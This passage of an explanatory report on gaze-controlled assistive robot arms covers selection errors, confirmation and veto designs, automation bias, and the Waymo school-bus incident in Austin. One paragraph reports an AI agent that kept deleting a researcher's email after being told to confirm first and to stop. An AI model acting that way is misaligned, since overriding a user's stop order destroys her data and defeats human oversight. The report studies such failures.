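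The usual solution for people who cannot use their hands is *dwell selection*, in which the user selects a target by looking at it for a set time. That time is hard to choose. Jacob puts an ordinary fixation, the pause between two jumps of the eye, at 200 to 600 milliseconds, so a threshold of 500 milliseconds would sometimes turn an ordinary look into a command. Yet Fischer-Janzen and colleagues estimate from their recordings that the same threshold would have registered only 70% of deliberate selections. Changing the threshold reduces one of these errors but increases the other.

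The 70% figure is rough. It counts the total time on the object, even if the gaze left and came back, so a system that required an unbroken look would probably have registered fewer selections. But the recordings cover only about a second, and a user who saw nothing happen would probably keep looking. Tay and colleagues' system requires a 2-second look. Few idle looks are likely to last that long, but the requirement makes every selection slower.

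Poor calibration can look like a slow dwell timer. Jacob noticed that when the calibration was slightly off in one part of the screen, the tracker placed the gaze just outside the target. If the user kept staring, the eye's small movements eventually carried the estimate onto the target and the selection went through. Letting users recalibrate that part of the screen made the system feel faster.

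Other interfaces use gaze only to point and require a separate action, such as pressing a button or pinching the fingers, to issue the command. The user can then look around without triggering anything. He and colleagues chose a button for this reason. *EyeTAP* (2020) uses voice input instead, for people who have limited movement or whose hands are busy, and reports performance at least comparable to that of a mouse. Some systems use a brain signal as the trigger. A person who can neither move nor speak may have to choose between a brain signal and dwell.

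Using a separate trigger can cause timing errors. In everyday tasks, the eyes move to the next object before the hand has finished with the last one. A user may therefore look at a cup, decide to press the switch, and already be looking at the sugar bowl when the switch closes. Highlighting the candidate object gives the user a chance to notice this, but they may still miss it.

Filtering by the state of the task, as the lunar arm does, needs no extra effort from the user. It works well when the task has a fixed order, because once the gripper holds a rock, the software can rule out other rocks as targets. The next step is harder to predict at a kitchen table. Software that offers only "drink" once the arm is holding a cup would hinder a user who wants to put the cup back.

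### Inferring what the user wants

Some designers try to infer the user's goal from where they naturally look, instead of requiring an explicit selection. Belardinelli's review *Gaze-based intention estimation* (2024) explains why this might work. When people handle objects, they look mostly at things that matter to the task, and their eyes reach an object about half a second to a second before their hand does. This makes gaze a good clue to the next movement. The wider purpose is harder to infer, since a person may reach for a cup to drink from it, fill it or clear it away.

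Aronson and Admoni, in *Gaze Complements Control Input for Goal Prediction During Assisted Teleoperation*, combined gaze with a joystick using Bayes' rule. Their software starts with a probability for each possible goal *g* and updates it after each joystick command *u*:

*p*(*g* | *u*) = *p*(*u* | *g*) *p*(*g*) / Σ *p*(*u* | *g′*) *p*(*g′*)

The sum runs over all possible goals *g′*. The term *p*(*u* | *g*) is the probability that a user with goal *g* would give command *u*. The software calculates it by assuming that people make mistakes but tend to choose movements toward their goal. Suppose two cups are equally likely to be the goal at first, and the user makes a movement that is three times as likely if he wants the left one. The probability that he wants the left cup then rises from 50% to 75%.

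A second model, trained on recordings of people doing a similar task, estimates the goal from gaze. The software multiplies the two estimates for each goal, then rescales the products to add up to one. If the joystick estimate for the left cup is 75% and the gaze estimate is 80%, the combined probability is (0.75 × 0.8)/(0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2), or about 92%. This method assumes that joystick input and gaze are independent given the goal.

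Aronson and Admoni tested the system with 12 people at home, who steered a robot arm in a laboratory towards one of two cups. Users generally began by moving the arm forward, which didn't show which cup they wanted, so an early glance could help. When the software predicted the goal from both joystick and gaze, the gaze indicated a goal early in 21 of 47 trials, late in 9 and not at all in 17. The trials with an early indication were shorter than those with the joystick alone. Over all the trials, adding gaze made no measurable difference, and predicting from gaze alone made the task slower.

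One reason is that people can use a robot to pick up a cup without looking at it in a way that reveals their goal. In 33 of 95 trials, participants made no goal-directed fixations. They knew the scene from earlier trials, could see the cups out of the corner of their eye, and had other things to watch, such as the gripper.

Wrong predictions did more harm than missing ones. If a participant happened to glance at the wrong cup, the software moved the arm towards it. The participant then looked at the gripper and the wrong cup to avoid a collision, and the software counted these glances as further evidence that he wanted that cup. When gaze was the only source of predictions, even pushing the joystick fully towards the other cup did not fix the problem. Participants described the arm as "adversarial", and some gave up and changed their goal to suit it. Eight of the 12 never noticed that the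 arm was responding to their gaze, so they had little chance of working out what was wrong.

This failure is more serious for oversight than an ordinary misreading, because the user's attempt to watch the robot made the error worse. It is also hard to detect afterwards, because if a participant gives in and takes the other cup, the record shows a successful grasp.

### Choosing the action as well as the object

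GAMMA uses a vision-language model, an AI model that can answer questions about images, to infer both the object and the action. A user who wants the arm to put a plant in a tray looks at the plant and then at the tray for at least 2 seconds each. The software marks these places with numbered dots in the robot's camera image. It then gives the model a list of actions the arm can perform and prompts the model to identify the objects near the dots and infer what the user wants to do with them. The robot may have to handle the objects in a different order from the one in which the user looked at them. For example, if the user looks at a glass of milk and then at a microwave, the robot has to open the microwave before it picks up the milk.

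Tay and colleagues tested several models on 30 table-top scenes they had designed and 45 scenes from a collection of robot recordings made in everyday settings. The best model, a version of Google's Gemini, inferred the intention correctly in 94% of the table-top scenes and 73% of the everyday scenes, where it had to pick the right instruction from ten. Newer models would probably be better at recognising objects that are partly hidden or look alike. They would still have to guess when the person's glances fit more than one request. For example, a glance at a bottle and then a cup could mean "pour" or "put these together".

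Six college students then used GAMMA and a simpler interface, a panel of on-screen buttons that each moved the arm in one direction while the user looked at it. GAMMA took less than half as much of the user's time as the panel. It generally inferred the right intention but often chose a poor grasp, and the students succeeded more often with the panel. Four of the six preferred the panel, citing more direct control and more consistent behaviour. With the panel, they could see an error developing and correct it, whereas GAMMA often needed another attempt. *Gaze2Act* (2026) instead feeds gaze continuously into the model that controls the arm's movement.

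The user can also choose the action by gaze. In *Eye-Tracking-Driven Control in Daily Task Assistance for Assistive Robotic Arms*, Fischer-Janzen, Wendt and Van Laerhoven (2026) attached small pictograms to objects, such as a "drink" symbol on a cup. The user looks at a pictogram to choose both the object and the task. The software then compares images from the user's glasses and the robot's camera to find the same object in both.

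One member of the research team tested the system by looking at a cup, a bottle and a fork in a fixed order, with no physical robot attached. In the main test, the software relayed 47.3% of the selections, and 97.1% of the relayed messages were correct, so about 46% of all selections got through correctly. Of the correct messages, 26 were for the bottle and only four each were for the cup and the fork, although the participant was supposed to look at all three equally often.

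In another test, the participant faced away from the robot's camera and looked at a different set of objects. The robot could not see any of them, so the software should have sent nothing, but it sent a message for 47.4% of the selections. Because every message in this test was a false alarm, its 97.9% success rate, the highest in the study, does not measure how reliably the system reads a choice. The researchers traced the false alarms to a low threshold for accepting a match between the two images and made it stricter.

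### Four kinds of selection error

These failures differ in what the user sees and in what he can do about them.

| Error | At the kitchen table | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong object | The arm goes to the sugar bowl | At most 2.9% of messages in the main test of the pictogram system |
| Right object, wrong action | The arm moves the cup aside instead of bringing it | No separate figure; errors of object and action together made up 6% of Tay and colleagues' table-top scenes and 27% of their everyday ones |
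| Command never intended | The arm sets off while the man is only looking | 47.4% of selections when the robot could not see the object |
| Command missed | The arm does not move | About 30% of deliberate looks with a 500-millisecond dwell; 52.7% of selections in the main test of the pictogram system |

The rates come from different tasks, so they do not establish which error is most common in general, but they show that a system can avoid wrong commands by missing many correct ones. The pictogram system's designers prefer this because they consider sending no message better than sending a wrong one. That is sensible for a command that starts a movement, since the user loses little by looking again. It would be dangerous for a stop command, because the arm keeps moving if the software misses the command.

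A wrong action on the right object is probably the hardest of these errors for the user to notice in advance. An outline around the cup shows that the software has found it, but the outline looks the same whether the arm is about to bring the cup or move it aside. The display would have to show the action too, for example with the pictogram.

These errors differ from judgement errors, such as choosing the cup of cleaning fluid in the belief that it holds water. The tests of GAMMA and the pictogram system could not reveal judgement errors because the experimenters decided what the participants should select. In ordinary use, a judgement error can be difficult to tell apart from a misread gaze. A log that records only "cup selected" is the same whether the man chose badly or the tracker put his gaze on the wrong cup. An investigator would need at least the raw gaze data and the camera image,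 and might still have to ask him what he meant to select.

### Who can use it

Gaze control is meant largely for people with severe paralysis, but almost all the performance figures above come from people without it. Chernysh and colleagues and Tay and colleagues tested students, and the only person to test the pictogram system was a member of the research team. In the Wizard of Oz work, people with severe motor disabilities took part only in an online survey. Fourteen of them, 9 relatives or friends, and 11 medical professionals watched a video of the arm and were asked whether they or the person they cared for could use it. Seventeen said yes, 3 said no, and 14 gave no answer. Only one respondent reported having used a robot arm before.

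Results from healthy participants are a reasonable guide to limits that everyone shares, such as the width of the fovea and the geometry of neighbouring objects, but a poorer guide to how well a tracker can follow a particular person's eyes. Fischer-Janzen and colleagues list fatigue, drooping eyelids, misaligned eyes and neurological conditions among the factors that can interfere with tracking.

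Tracking can be difficult even without them. Aronson, Santini and colleagues (2018), in *Eye-Hand Behavior in Human-Robot Shared Manipulation*, recorded the gaze of 24 able-bodied people using a robot arm to pick up food with a fork. Only 36% of the trials met their standard for data quality. The causes they list include slipping glasses, eyelashes, eyelid shape and make-up. Their standard was strict, and some of the rejected recordings might have been good enough to pick out a plate. But a disabled user who relies on the tracker to eat can't discard a bad recording as a researcher can.

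The man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis in Card and colleagues' implant study is an exception, since he tested an eye tracker himself. He got better results with larger squares, which fits the finding that healthy users select large, well-separated targets much more easily, but his results come from one person.

Testing with students can bias the results in more than one direction. The students had three minutes to practise with each interface Tay and colleagues compared. Someone who used an arm every day could learn where its tracker is unreliable and move the cup away from the sugar bowl, or ask someone else to move it. Tay and colleagues also note that people without substantial mobility impairments are especially likely to favour systems that leave them more control, so the students' preference for the slower panel may not hold for someone who finds it exhausting to steer an arm with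 their eyes for every sip of water.

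## What a confirmation step catches and what it misses

A misread glance does no harm while the robot arm stays still. If a man in a wheelchair looks at a cup and the software outlines the sugar bowl, he can look again instead of pressing his switch to confirm, and he loses only a few seconds. The argument for oversight also assumes that he notices the wrong outline before he presses.

### Permission, consent and veto

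A confirmation, which authorises the robot to act on a selection, is useful only if the robot cannot move without it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for a user, to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting her email anyway and continued after she told it to stop. No mechanism enforced her request, whereas the lunar arm's confirmation button is part of the mechanism.

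Informed consent to a plan covers much more than one action. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes an automated laboratory where a person approves a whole campaign once, including its objective, method, candidate samples and budget. The software then submits samples, analyses the results and repeats failed measurements without asking again, but it cannot go outside the approved samples or exceed the budget. To give informed consent to such a plan, a person has to understand what it involves and how it might go wrong. The man who presses his switch has seen an outline around a cup, so he has agreed to a target but knows little about the plan.

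With a *veto*, the robot announces what it is about to do and goes ahead unless someone stops it, whereas under a confirmation rule it waits for approval. Software can also request human input only when something looks risky, a pattern that *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) calls an escalation trigger. Waymo's cars use remote assistance in roughly this way.

### What a check is worth

Suppose the system misreads a share *e* of selections and the user notices a share *c* of the misreadings. The robot then carries out a wrong action in

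*e* × (1 − *c*)

of selections. With 5% of selections misread and 90% of the misreadings noticed, 0.5% of selections end in a wrong action. If the user notices only half, the figure is 2.5%. Over 200 selections, that is 1 wrong action against 5, and without any confirmation there would be 10.

The check takes time, and the user will sometimes reject a selection that was right. Let *t* be the time to check and press, *s* the time to select again, *r* the share of correct selections that the user rejects, and *L* the time it takes to put a wrong action right. Ignoring further errors in the repeated selections, confirmation saves time overall if

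*e* *c* (*L* − *s*) > *t* + (1 − *e*) *r* *s*

If checking takes 1 second, selecting again takes 3, and the user rejects 2% of correct selections, confirmation saves time overall when a wrong action wastes more than about 26 seconds. If the user notices only half of the misreadings, the threshold rises to about 45 seconds. Fetching the wrong object, such as a sugar bowl, and putting it back could easily take a robot arm that long. If the arm could fetch a cup of cleaning fluid by mistake, a check is worth having even if it is slow.

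The calculation assumes the person is available to answer. When one person at a desk serves many machines, requests can queue, as Waymo's confirmation requests did in San Francisco.

### Approval or veto

If the user dozes off or the system fails to register a switch press, a robot arm that needs approval stays where it is, but an arm that waits only for a veto goes ahead.

For a veto to work, the user has to notice the error, respond before the time runs out, and have the system register the response. If each of these three steps succeeds 90% of the time, he stops only 73% of the wrong actions. Of the 10 misreadings in 200 selections, between 2 and 3 would go ahead, compared with 1 under approval if he notices errors equally often. But he has to act only when something is wrong, which might mean about 10 presses instead of about 200, a large reduction for someone who finds each press tiring.

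People's preferences don't clearly favour either confirming an action first or being able to undo it afterwards. In *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support*, You and Zhou (2026) tested three versions of a system that recognises medicines and records when the user takes them. In the first, the user confirmed each entry before the system saved it; in the second, the system saved the entry at once and offered an undo button; and in the third, everything was automatic. Of the 32 people who tried all three, 17 liked the undo version best, 12 preferred confirming and 3 preferred full automation. Ratings of safety, dignity and satisfaction did not differ reliably between the confirmation and undo versions, and both scored better than full automation.

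Undo is more forgiving than a veto because the user can reverse an action after it has happened. That works for an entry in a medication record but not for a spilled drink. The study also measured opinions and did not count the wrong entries that people caught. Its interviews with 11 older adults are still relevant to users of robot arms. Some of those with poor memory, weak eyesight or a hand tremor preferred full automation because they found repeated confirmation to be an extra task.

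You and Zhou suggest matching the rule to the action, with undo for routine actions that have serious consequences and explicit confirmation for rare ones. Similarly, a robot arm could require confirmation before bringing a hot drink to the user's face but not before turning towards the table. The software would have to distinguish dangerous actions from safe ones, which requires identifying the object correctly.

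### The same eyes and the same screen

The product *e* × (1 − *c*) is correct only if *c* is the share of the system's actual errors that the person notices. A laboratory test can easily give a different value for *c*.

A confirmation step can catch fewer errors in use than in testing, because the user sometimes confuses the same objects that the tracker does. Suppose there are six objects on the table, and the one next to the cup is another cup that looks much like it. If the software outlines the other cup, the man notices half the time, and if it outlines any other wrong object, he always notices. In a test that spreads errors evenly across the five wrong objects, he notices 90% of them. But gaze errors tend to land on objects near the target. If 80% of the real errors fall on the other cup, he notices 60% of them, and 4 wrong actions in 200 selections get through instead of the 1 that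 the test would predict.

The confirmation step can also use the same equipment as the selection. A user who confirms by looking at "yes" or "no" on a screen depends on the tracker that may just have misread his gaze. If its calibration has drifted by 4 centimetres to the left, it can place his gaze on the wrong object and then read his "no" as a "yes". Placing the two answers far apart reduces this risk, and a head switch avoids it. Tiredness is harder to design around because drooping eyelids degrade the tracking just as the user becomes less careful about checking it.

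A different switch does not help with judgement errors, such as mistaking the cleaning fluid for water, because the outline appears where the man expects it.

A correct outline also doesn't show the path the arm will take, how it will grip the cup, or how hard. Approval prompts for computer agents have a similar gap. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents that work on people's files, and in 31 of them an uninformative approval prompt contributed to the problem. The prompts showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a person who lets an agent run a script with a routine name also authorises any code inside it. Pressing the switch for an outlined cup likewise authorises whatever movement the planner then produces.

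A display could draw the planned path before the user presses, so he might notice that it runs through the vase. Grip force is harder to draw. Each addition also gives him more to inspect, which raises *t* and may tempt him to skip the inspection.

### Gaze plus imagined movement

The second act can be more independent if it comes from a different part of the body. Zhang, Dossa and colleagues combined an eye-tracking headset with a cap of scalp electrodes in *An Augmented Reality Brain-Robot Interface for Generalist Robot Arm Manipulation* (2026). Eighteen healthy participants used both to direct a robot arm through three household tasks: having a drink and putting the mug in a rack, putting a spoon in a drawer, and putting a plate in an oven.

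The participant looked at an object for 3 seconds, and the headset displayed its name. The labels "Place" and "Use" then appeared beside it. The participant chose "Place" by imagining pushing something away with the left arm, or "Use" by imagining pulling something closer with the right. A decoder accepted the choice after producing the same answer three times in a row. The chosen command then appeared as text that filled up over 5 seconds, and then the robot arm carried it out. If the participant looked away during those 5 seconds, the robot arm carried out the opposite command.

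The decoder alone was unreliable. In tests on recorded signals, it chose correctly between two answers 70% of the time on average, with accuracy ranging from 60% to 94% across participants. In live use, accuracy rose to 86%. Zhang and colleagues credit both the three-in-a-row rule and the participants' corrections by looking away, so we can't tell from the 86% how many errors people caught during the countdown. The arm completed 144 of 146 steps, and both failures happened while it was placing the mug.

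The imagined movement is a weaker safeguard than it may appear, because it selects between two actions instead of confirming one. The decoder was trained only on the two imagined movements, with no category for "neither", so a participant who imagined nothing might still set off a command. If the decoder's answers were coin tosses, it would produce the required three identical answers in a row after seven answers on average. The participant can prevent this by looking away before the decoder settles on a movement, which cancels the selection.

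The countdown after that lets the participant veto the action, but rejecting "Use" means requesting "Place". This is efficient if the object is right and the decoder has only confused the two actions. A participant who realises during the countdown that the system has picked the wrong object has no correct option. Someone who turns towards a sudden noise can also trigger an unintended action, which is another instance of the Midas-touch problem. The veto also relies on the eye tracker, so a tracking fault could affect both the choice of object and the attempt to correct the command.

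The separate channel helps in one respect, because noise in the brain signals has little to do with eye-tracker errors. The participant also reads the result before anything moves. But it adds a good deal of time. Tasks took 112 to 132 seconds on average, and the arm was carrying out commands for only 39 to 46 of them. The 3-second look and the 5-second countdown add 8 seconds to every action, and decoding, retries and resetting the arm probably account for much of the rest. People with severe paralysis might accept that delay if they have no faster way to give commands, but none took part.

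### Pressing yes out of habit

Users may also notice a smaller share of errors as they gain practice. Two possible causes are *automation bias*, the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes even when visible evidence contradicts it, and *habituation*, the weakening of a person's response to a repeated prompt. After 190 correct outlines, the man in the wheelchair may press his switch out of habit when he wants a drink, without checking the outline.

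The recent measurements come mostly from software agents, which show permission prompts far more often than any laboratory robot arm. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of people who work in software, cites a finding that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 93% of its permission prompts. One interviewee clicked through repeated prompts without looking at them closely, and another sometimes switched to a mode without prompts.

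The 93% approval rate is weaker evidence of carelessness than it looks, because a perfect checker would approve 95% of the outlines in the kitchen if 95% of them were correct. To judge carelessness from an approval rate, we also need to know the share of bad proposals that people approved.

In the reports about agents and files, user review contributed to the problem in 105 of the 290 cases. In 80 of those, the agent acted without a confirmation prompt, and *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* notes that some users choose this to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. These figures cover reported cases, so they don't measure how often a prompt prevented harm.

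Yan measured how often people approved actions they should have refused. In the experiment, 113 participants without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action. Another group began by setting a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something. An AI model reviewed the actions for a third group.

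The standing rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group using them blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer of the unrequested actions than the group that judged every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). With automated review, the share blocked was between those of the other two groups. A person had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead under the rules. These results suggest that repeated prompts are not the main reason people stop checking.

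The group with rules set 140 rules, four per person, which implies that it had 35 members and faced 245 unrequested actions. About 60% of those actions went ahead. By the same calculation, people who judged every action still let through about 40% of the unrequested ones. If the man in the wheelchair missed about 40% of misreadings, he would get 4 wrong actions in 200 selections.

His actual figure could be better or worse. It could be better because seeing an outline around a sugar bowl is easier than judging whether an email goes beyond a request. It could be worse because 7 of 18 actions in the experiment were bad, which gave participants more reason for suspicion than a tracker that errs once in 20 selections. The experiment is good evidence against the idea that cutting the number of prompts is enough to restore attention. It provides little evidence about long-term habituation because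 nobody faced more than 18 prompts, and a person who uses an arm every day could face that many in a morning.

### The school bus in Austin

Shortly before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in the right westbound lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required approaching drivers to stop. It was daylight, with clear weather and a dry road.

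The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used video to reconstruct what happened next. According to its report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then overtook the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance a question: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the Waymo car on its right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car set off and passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same, but there was no crash.

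On these facts, the agent made a judgement error. The agent could answer "Yes" or "No", and the car received the "No" and acted on it. A perfect input channel would have delivered the same answer. It would be an input error only if the agent had meant to answer "Yes" and pressed the wrong button, and the NTSB has not explained why the agent answered "No".

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey raised two other possibilities, that the agent had no US driving licence and that a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. The first seems unlikely because the Waymo agents without US licences work abroad. Waymo gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for its US centres, which is too short to explain missing the signals on a bus that several cars had already passed, but the connection could have been slower than usual that morning.

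An "Are you sure?" prompt would probably have caught a slip of the finger. It would have been less likely to correct a mistaken belief, because the same person would have looked at the same pictures. The wording of the question may matter more. The agent answered a question about a fact, and that answer in effect permitted a manoeuvre. A prompt stating that the car would drive past the bus would at least have shown the agent the consequence.

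Remote staff often answer questions of this form. The Autopian's *A lot of the reactions to Waymo AVs using human intervention* quotes Waymo saying that many of them are multiple choice. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, points to an earlier mishap in which a remote assistant supplied the colour of a traffic light. Koopman argues that a person who supplies such a fact is doing part of the driving. This matters for oversight because a single bit from the remote assistant can decide whether the car moves.

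The NTSB's account, released on 3 March 2026, is preliminary and does not determine a cause, so the headline in the trade magazine School Bus Fleet, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), goes too far. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected a final report to take 12 to 24 months, and none had appeared by early December 2026.

Some of these incidents stem from software rather than remote staff. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US vehicle safety regulator, NHTSA, describes a software fault that let Waymo cars stop for a school bus and then start moving again before its signals were off. Waymo said it had updated all the affected cars by November 2025, but most of the known violations happened after that, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*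 (2026). The regulator opened a new inquiry on 9 November 2026 into whether the fix had worked. Waymo replied that its cars had received no citations since March.

The car in Austin had correctly stopped, but it drove on after an agent gave it dangerous advice. Waymo (2024) had described a safeguard against bad answers, explaining that its cars keep using other information after they receive an agent's input. Every company that replied to Markey's office also assured it that its cars would ignore dangerous advice.

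One likely reason is that the car's check on the agent's answer was not independent. If the car queried the agent because its software had low confidence in its reading of the signals, the software had little basis for overruling the answer. A second agent who answered without seeing the first reply would be a more independent check, though both agents would depend on the same cameras. Waymo could also require the car to wait until its own software detects that the stop arms have folded in, whatever an agent answers. That would leave some cars stuck behind buses whose signals are already off, and a remote agent could not release them.

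## What changes when the robot carries out the movement

A robot arm can fail even when the person's choice is right. The man in the wheelchair looks at the cup, the screen outlines it, and he presses his switch, but the arm grips the cup so loosely that it slips out on the way to him. The Waymo car in Austin had a different problem, because it did what the remote agent intended, but the agent's answer was wrong. The argument for oversight assumes that the robot does what the person intended, which depends on the software and the motors once he has pressed the switch.

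### Moving rocks on a simulated Moon

A study by He and colleagues at King's College London compared steering a robot arm with choosing its targets. Sixteen people aged 21 to 29 wore virtual-reality headsets and used a simulated arm to move rocks from the ground to a platform. In one mode, they steered the gripper with a joystick from start to finish. In the other, they chose each rock and its landing spot by gaze and a button press, and the arm moved the rock automatically.

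The experiment also varied how precisely the rocks had to land and how busy the operator was. In half the trials, a rock could go anywhere on the 30-centimetre-wide platform, and in the other half, each rock had to land in its own 10-centimetre square. Some trials had no second task. In others, participants heard a sound every 8 to 15 seconds, either a routine radio check, which they acknowledged with any button, or an oxygen or temperature alarm, which needed a particular button. Everyone completed all 12 combinations (2 × 2 × 3) with three rocks in each, for a total of 576 rocks.

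| Measure | Joystick | Gaze, with the arm moving itself |
|---|---|---|
| Time per rock | 47.65 s | 18.43 s |
| Part of that spent grasping | 27.8 s | 6.6 s |
| Part of that spent placing | 19.9 s | 11.8 s |
| Success, anywhere on the platform | 144 of 144 | 144 of 144 |
| Success, 10-centimetre square | 135 of 144 (93.8%) | 126 of 144 (87.5%) |
| Mean distance from centre, whole platform | 7.50 cm | 6.29 cm |
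| Mean distance from centre, 10-centimetre square | 2.43 cm | 4.12 cm |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 32.54 | 18.26 |
| Share of gaze on the gripper | 32% | 8% |
| Share of gaze on the platform | 20% | 39% |

The *NASA-TLX* is a questionnaire on which people rate a task's workload, here from 0 to 100. Participants filled it in once for each mode after finishing all the trials. Their scores varied widely, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference between modes runs from about 4 to 24 points.

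The second task slowed people less when the arm moved itself. The sounds added 3% to 20% to the joystick times and 1% to 7% to the gaze times, depending on the condition. The advantage almost disappeared when participants had to handle alarms while aiming for the small squares. None of the four separate comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but the difference was significant when He and colleagues combined the conditions. Participants answered the sounds about equally fast and accurately in both modes.

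With the whole platform available, gaze placements landed slightly closer to the centre. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because the task did not require placing rocks at the centre and three rocks could not all fit there. The small squares are a better test of precision, and misses there doubled from 9 to 18.

### The last few centimetres

A joystick operator who sees the rock hanging too far to the left can nudge it before opening the gripper. Operators took the time to do this. Aiming for a small square added 8.7 seconds per rock with the joystick but only 2.0 seconds with gaze. Once operators confirmed a spot by gaze, they could not adjust where the rock would land. He et al. attribute the reversal in precision to the loss of these small corrections, together with errors in the gaze estimate and the arm's positioning.

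Those errors are small individually. Calibration kept the gaze error below one degree, which is 1.7 centimetres at 1 metre. The controller counted a movement as complete once the gripper was within 1 centimetre of its target, and it released the rock 5 centimetres above the surface. But the rock's centre had to end up within 5 centimetres of the middle of the square in each direction, so together the errors could easily use up the margin. A rock dropped at random inside the square would land 3.8 centimetres from the middle on average. The gaze mode averaged 4.12 centimetres, although a few large misses could have raised that figure.

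Part of the loss comes from a design choice and would not affect every autonomous arm. The software took the landing spot directly from the point of gaze, but it could have aimed for the middle of the square the operator was looking at. That fix only works on a surface with marked places, which a kitchen table doesn't have.

The speed may still be worth the extra misses. For the small squares, the published averages imply about 52 seconds per rock with the joystick and about 19 with gaze, a saving of 33 seconds. Gaze caused one extra miss in every 16 rocks, so it saves time overall unless a miss takes more than about 520 seconds to correct. Moving a rock a few centimetres should take far less than that. But if the arm misses the table when putting down a cup of hot coffee, the spill could burn someone, and cleanup time doesn't measure that harm.

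The operator might also have been unable to correct a miss by gaze. Only rocks on the ground counted as targets for grasping, so the operator apparently could no longer select a rock that had landed on the platform outside its square.

He and colleagues propose a system for an operator who would choose targets by gaze and let the arm do the routine movement, but who could take over by hand when the task needed more precision. Their participants' preferences fit this plan, since they favoured gaze for loose placement and a slight majority favoured the joystick for the small squares. An astronaut could take over this way, but the man in the wheelchair might not be able to use his hands.

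### What the experiment leaves untested

The conditions differed in both the input device and the division of labour. No participant used the joystick to select a rock for the arm to fetch on its own, or used gaze to steer the gripper, so the results cannot separate the effect of gaze from the effect of letting the arm move itself. He and colleagues therefore describe their study as a comparison of the arrangements as a whole.

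Timing also started at different moments. With the joystick, it started when the participant first moved the gripper, so time spent choosing a rock beforehand did not count. With gaze, it started when the arm reached its waiting position, so looking, choosing and confirming all counted, which put gaze at a disadvantage. But the arm's trip back to that position did not count, whereas joystick users probably had to steer back from the platform while being timed. The return trip can hardly explain the whole gap, because the entire placing phase with gaze, including carrying the rock across, took 11.8 seconds. Adding another 11.8 seconds for the return would bring the total to only about 30 seconds.

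For oversight, it matters more that operators had very few robot errors to catch. The simulator supplied the exact position of every rock, and He and colleagues introduced no faults. When the arm reached a joint limit and could not finish, they ended the attempt and had the participant repeat it. They analysed only the last complete trial, so the results exclude the attempts that most resembled a robot failure. They also describe no command for cancelling a movement after confirmation, so an operator who saw the arm going wrong might have been unable to intervene.

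The gaze recordings suggest that operators would have missed some faults. Participants watched the gripper for roughly 15 seconds per rock with the joystick and 1.5 seconds when the arm moved itself, estimated by multiplying the gripper's share of gaze by the time per rock. They also shifted their gaze between the rock, the gripper and the platform less often, about 28 times a minute instead of 50. He and colleagues interpret this as a change from tracking the arm to supervising the outcome, which is plausible, though participants looked at the platform partly to choose a landing spot. Someone watching the platform will see that a rock has landed in the wrong place, but is less likely to see it slipping from the gripper while there is still time to stop.

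The experiment is good evidence that choosing targets is faster and less tiring than steering, at least with a reliable arm, but weak evidence about whether people can oversee an arm that makes mistakes.

### Changing the input and keeping the robot

*GEAR* (Shahid, Moroncelli and colleagues, 2025) came closer to isolating the effect of gaze. Thirty people worked at an assembly bench while a robot fetched parts out of their reach. Each person requested parts by looking at them in one trial and by tapping pictures on a touchscreen in another, and the robot fetched them by itself in both. In the gaze trial, the software averaged the last 0.6 to 0.8 seconds of looking to filter out brief glances. A voice then announced the chosen part, and the robot set off without waiting for confirmation.

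Half the participants assembled two sets of gears, and their average workload score was 17.39 with gaze and 24.39 with the touchscreen, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The other half assembled one set of gears while fastening screws, and their average was 16.28 with gaze and 26.17 with the touchscreen, a statistically significant difference. Neither group was reliably faster with gaze or rated it as more usable.

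Gaze saved no clear amount of time when the robot did the same work for both inputs, so most of the 29 seconds saved per rock in the lunar experiment probably came from letting the arm move itself. Gaze may also have contributed to the lower workload in that experiment, since workload was lower with gaze here too, where the robot's role did not change. These are loose inferences, because one experiment compared gaze with a touchscreen and the other with a joystick, and each group had only 15 people.

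Wrong selections were negligible in this study. In a check with 15 of the participants, the recorded gaze mostly fell inside the outline of the part they were looking at, so selecting parts was easier than it would be on a crowded table. Shahid and colleagues suggest trying denser arrangements. Sixteen people preferred gaze because it left their hands free and let them keep their attention on the work. Fourteen preferred the touchscreen because they were used to such screens or found the eye-tracking glasses uncomfortable. Half of all participants had taken off their own glasses to wear the eye-tracking ones.

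### The right choice and the wrong movement

The lunar arm only had to move to known coordinates. Many newer robots instead use a *learned policy*, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. A gaze interface could pass the user's choice to such a policy as a written instruction such as "pick up the red cup", but the instruction might have no effect on the robot's movements.

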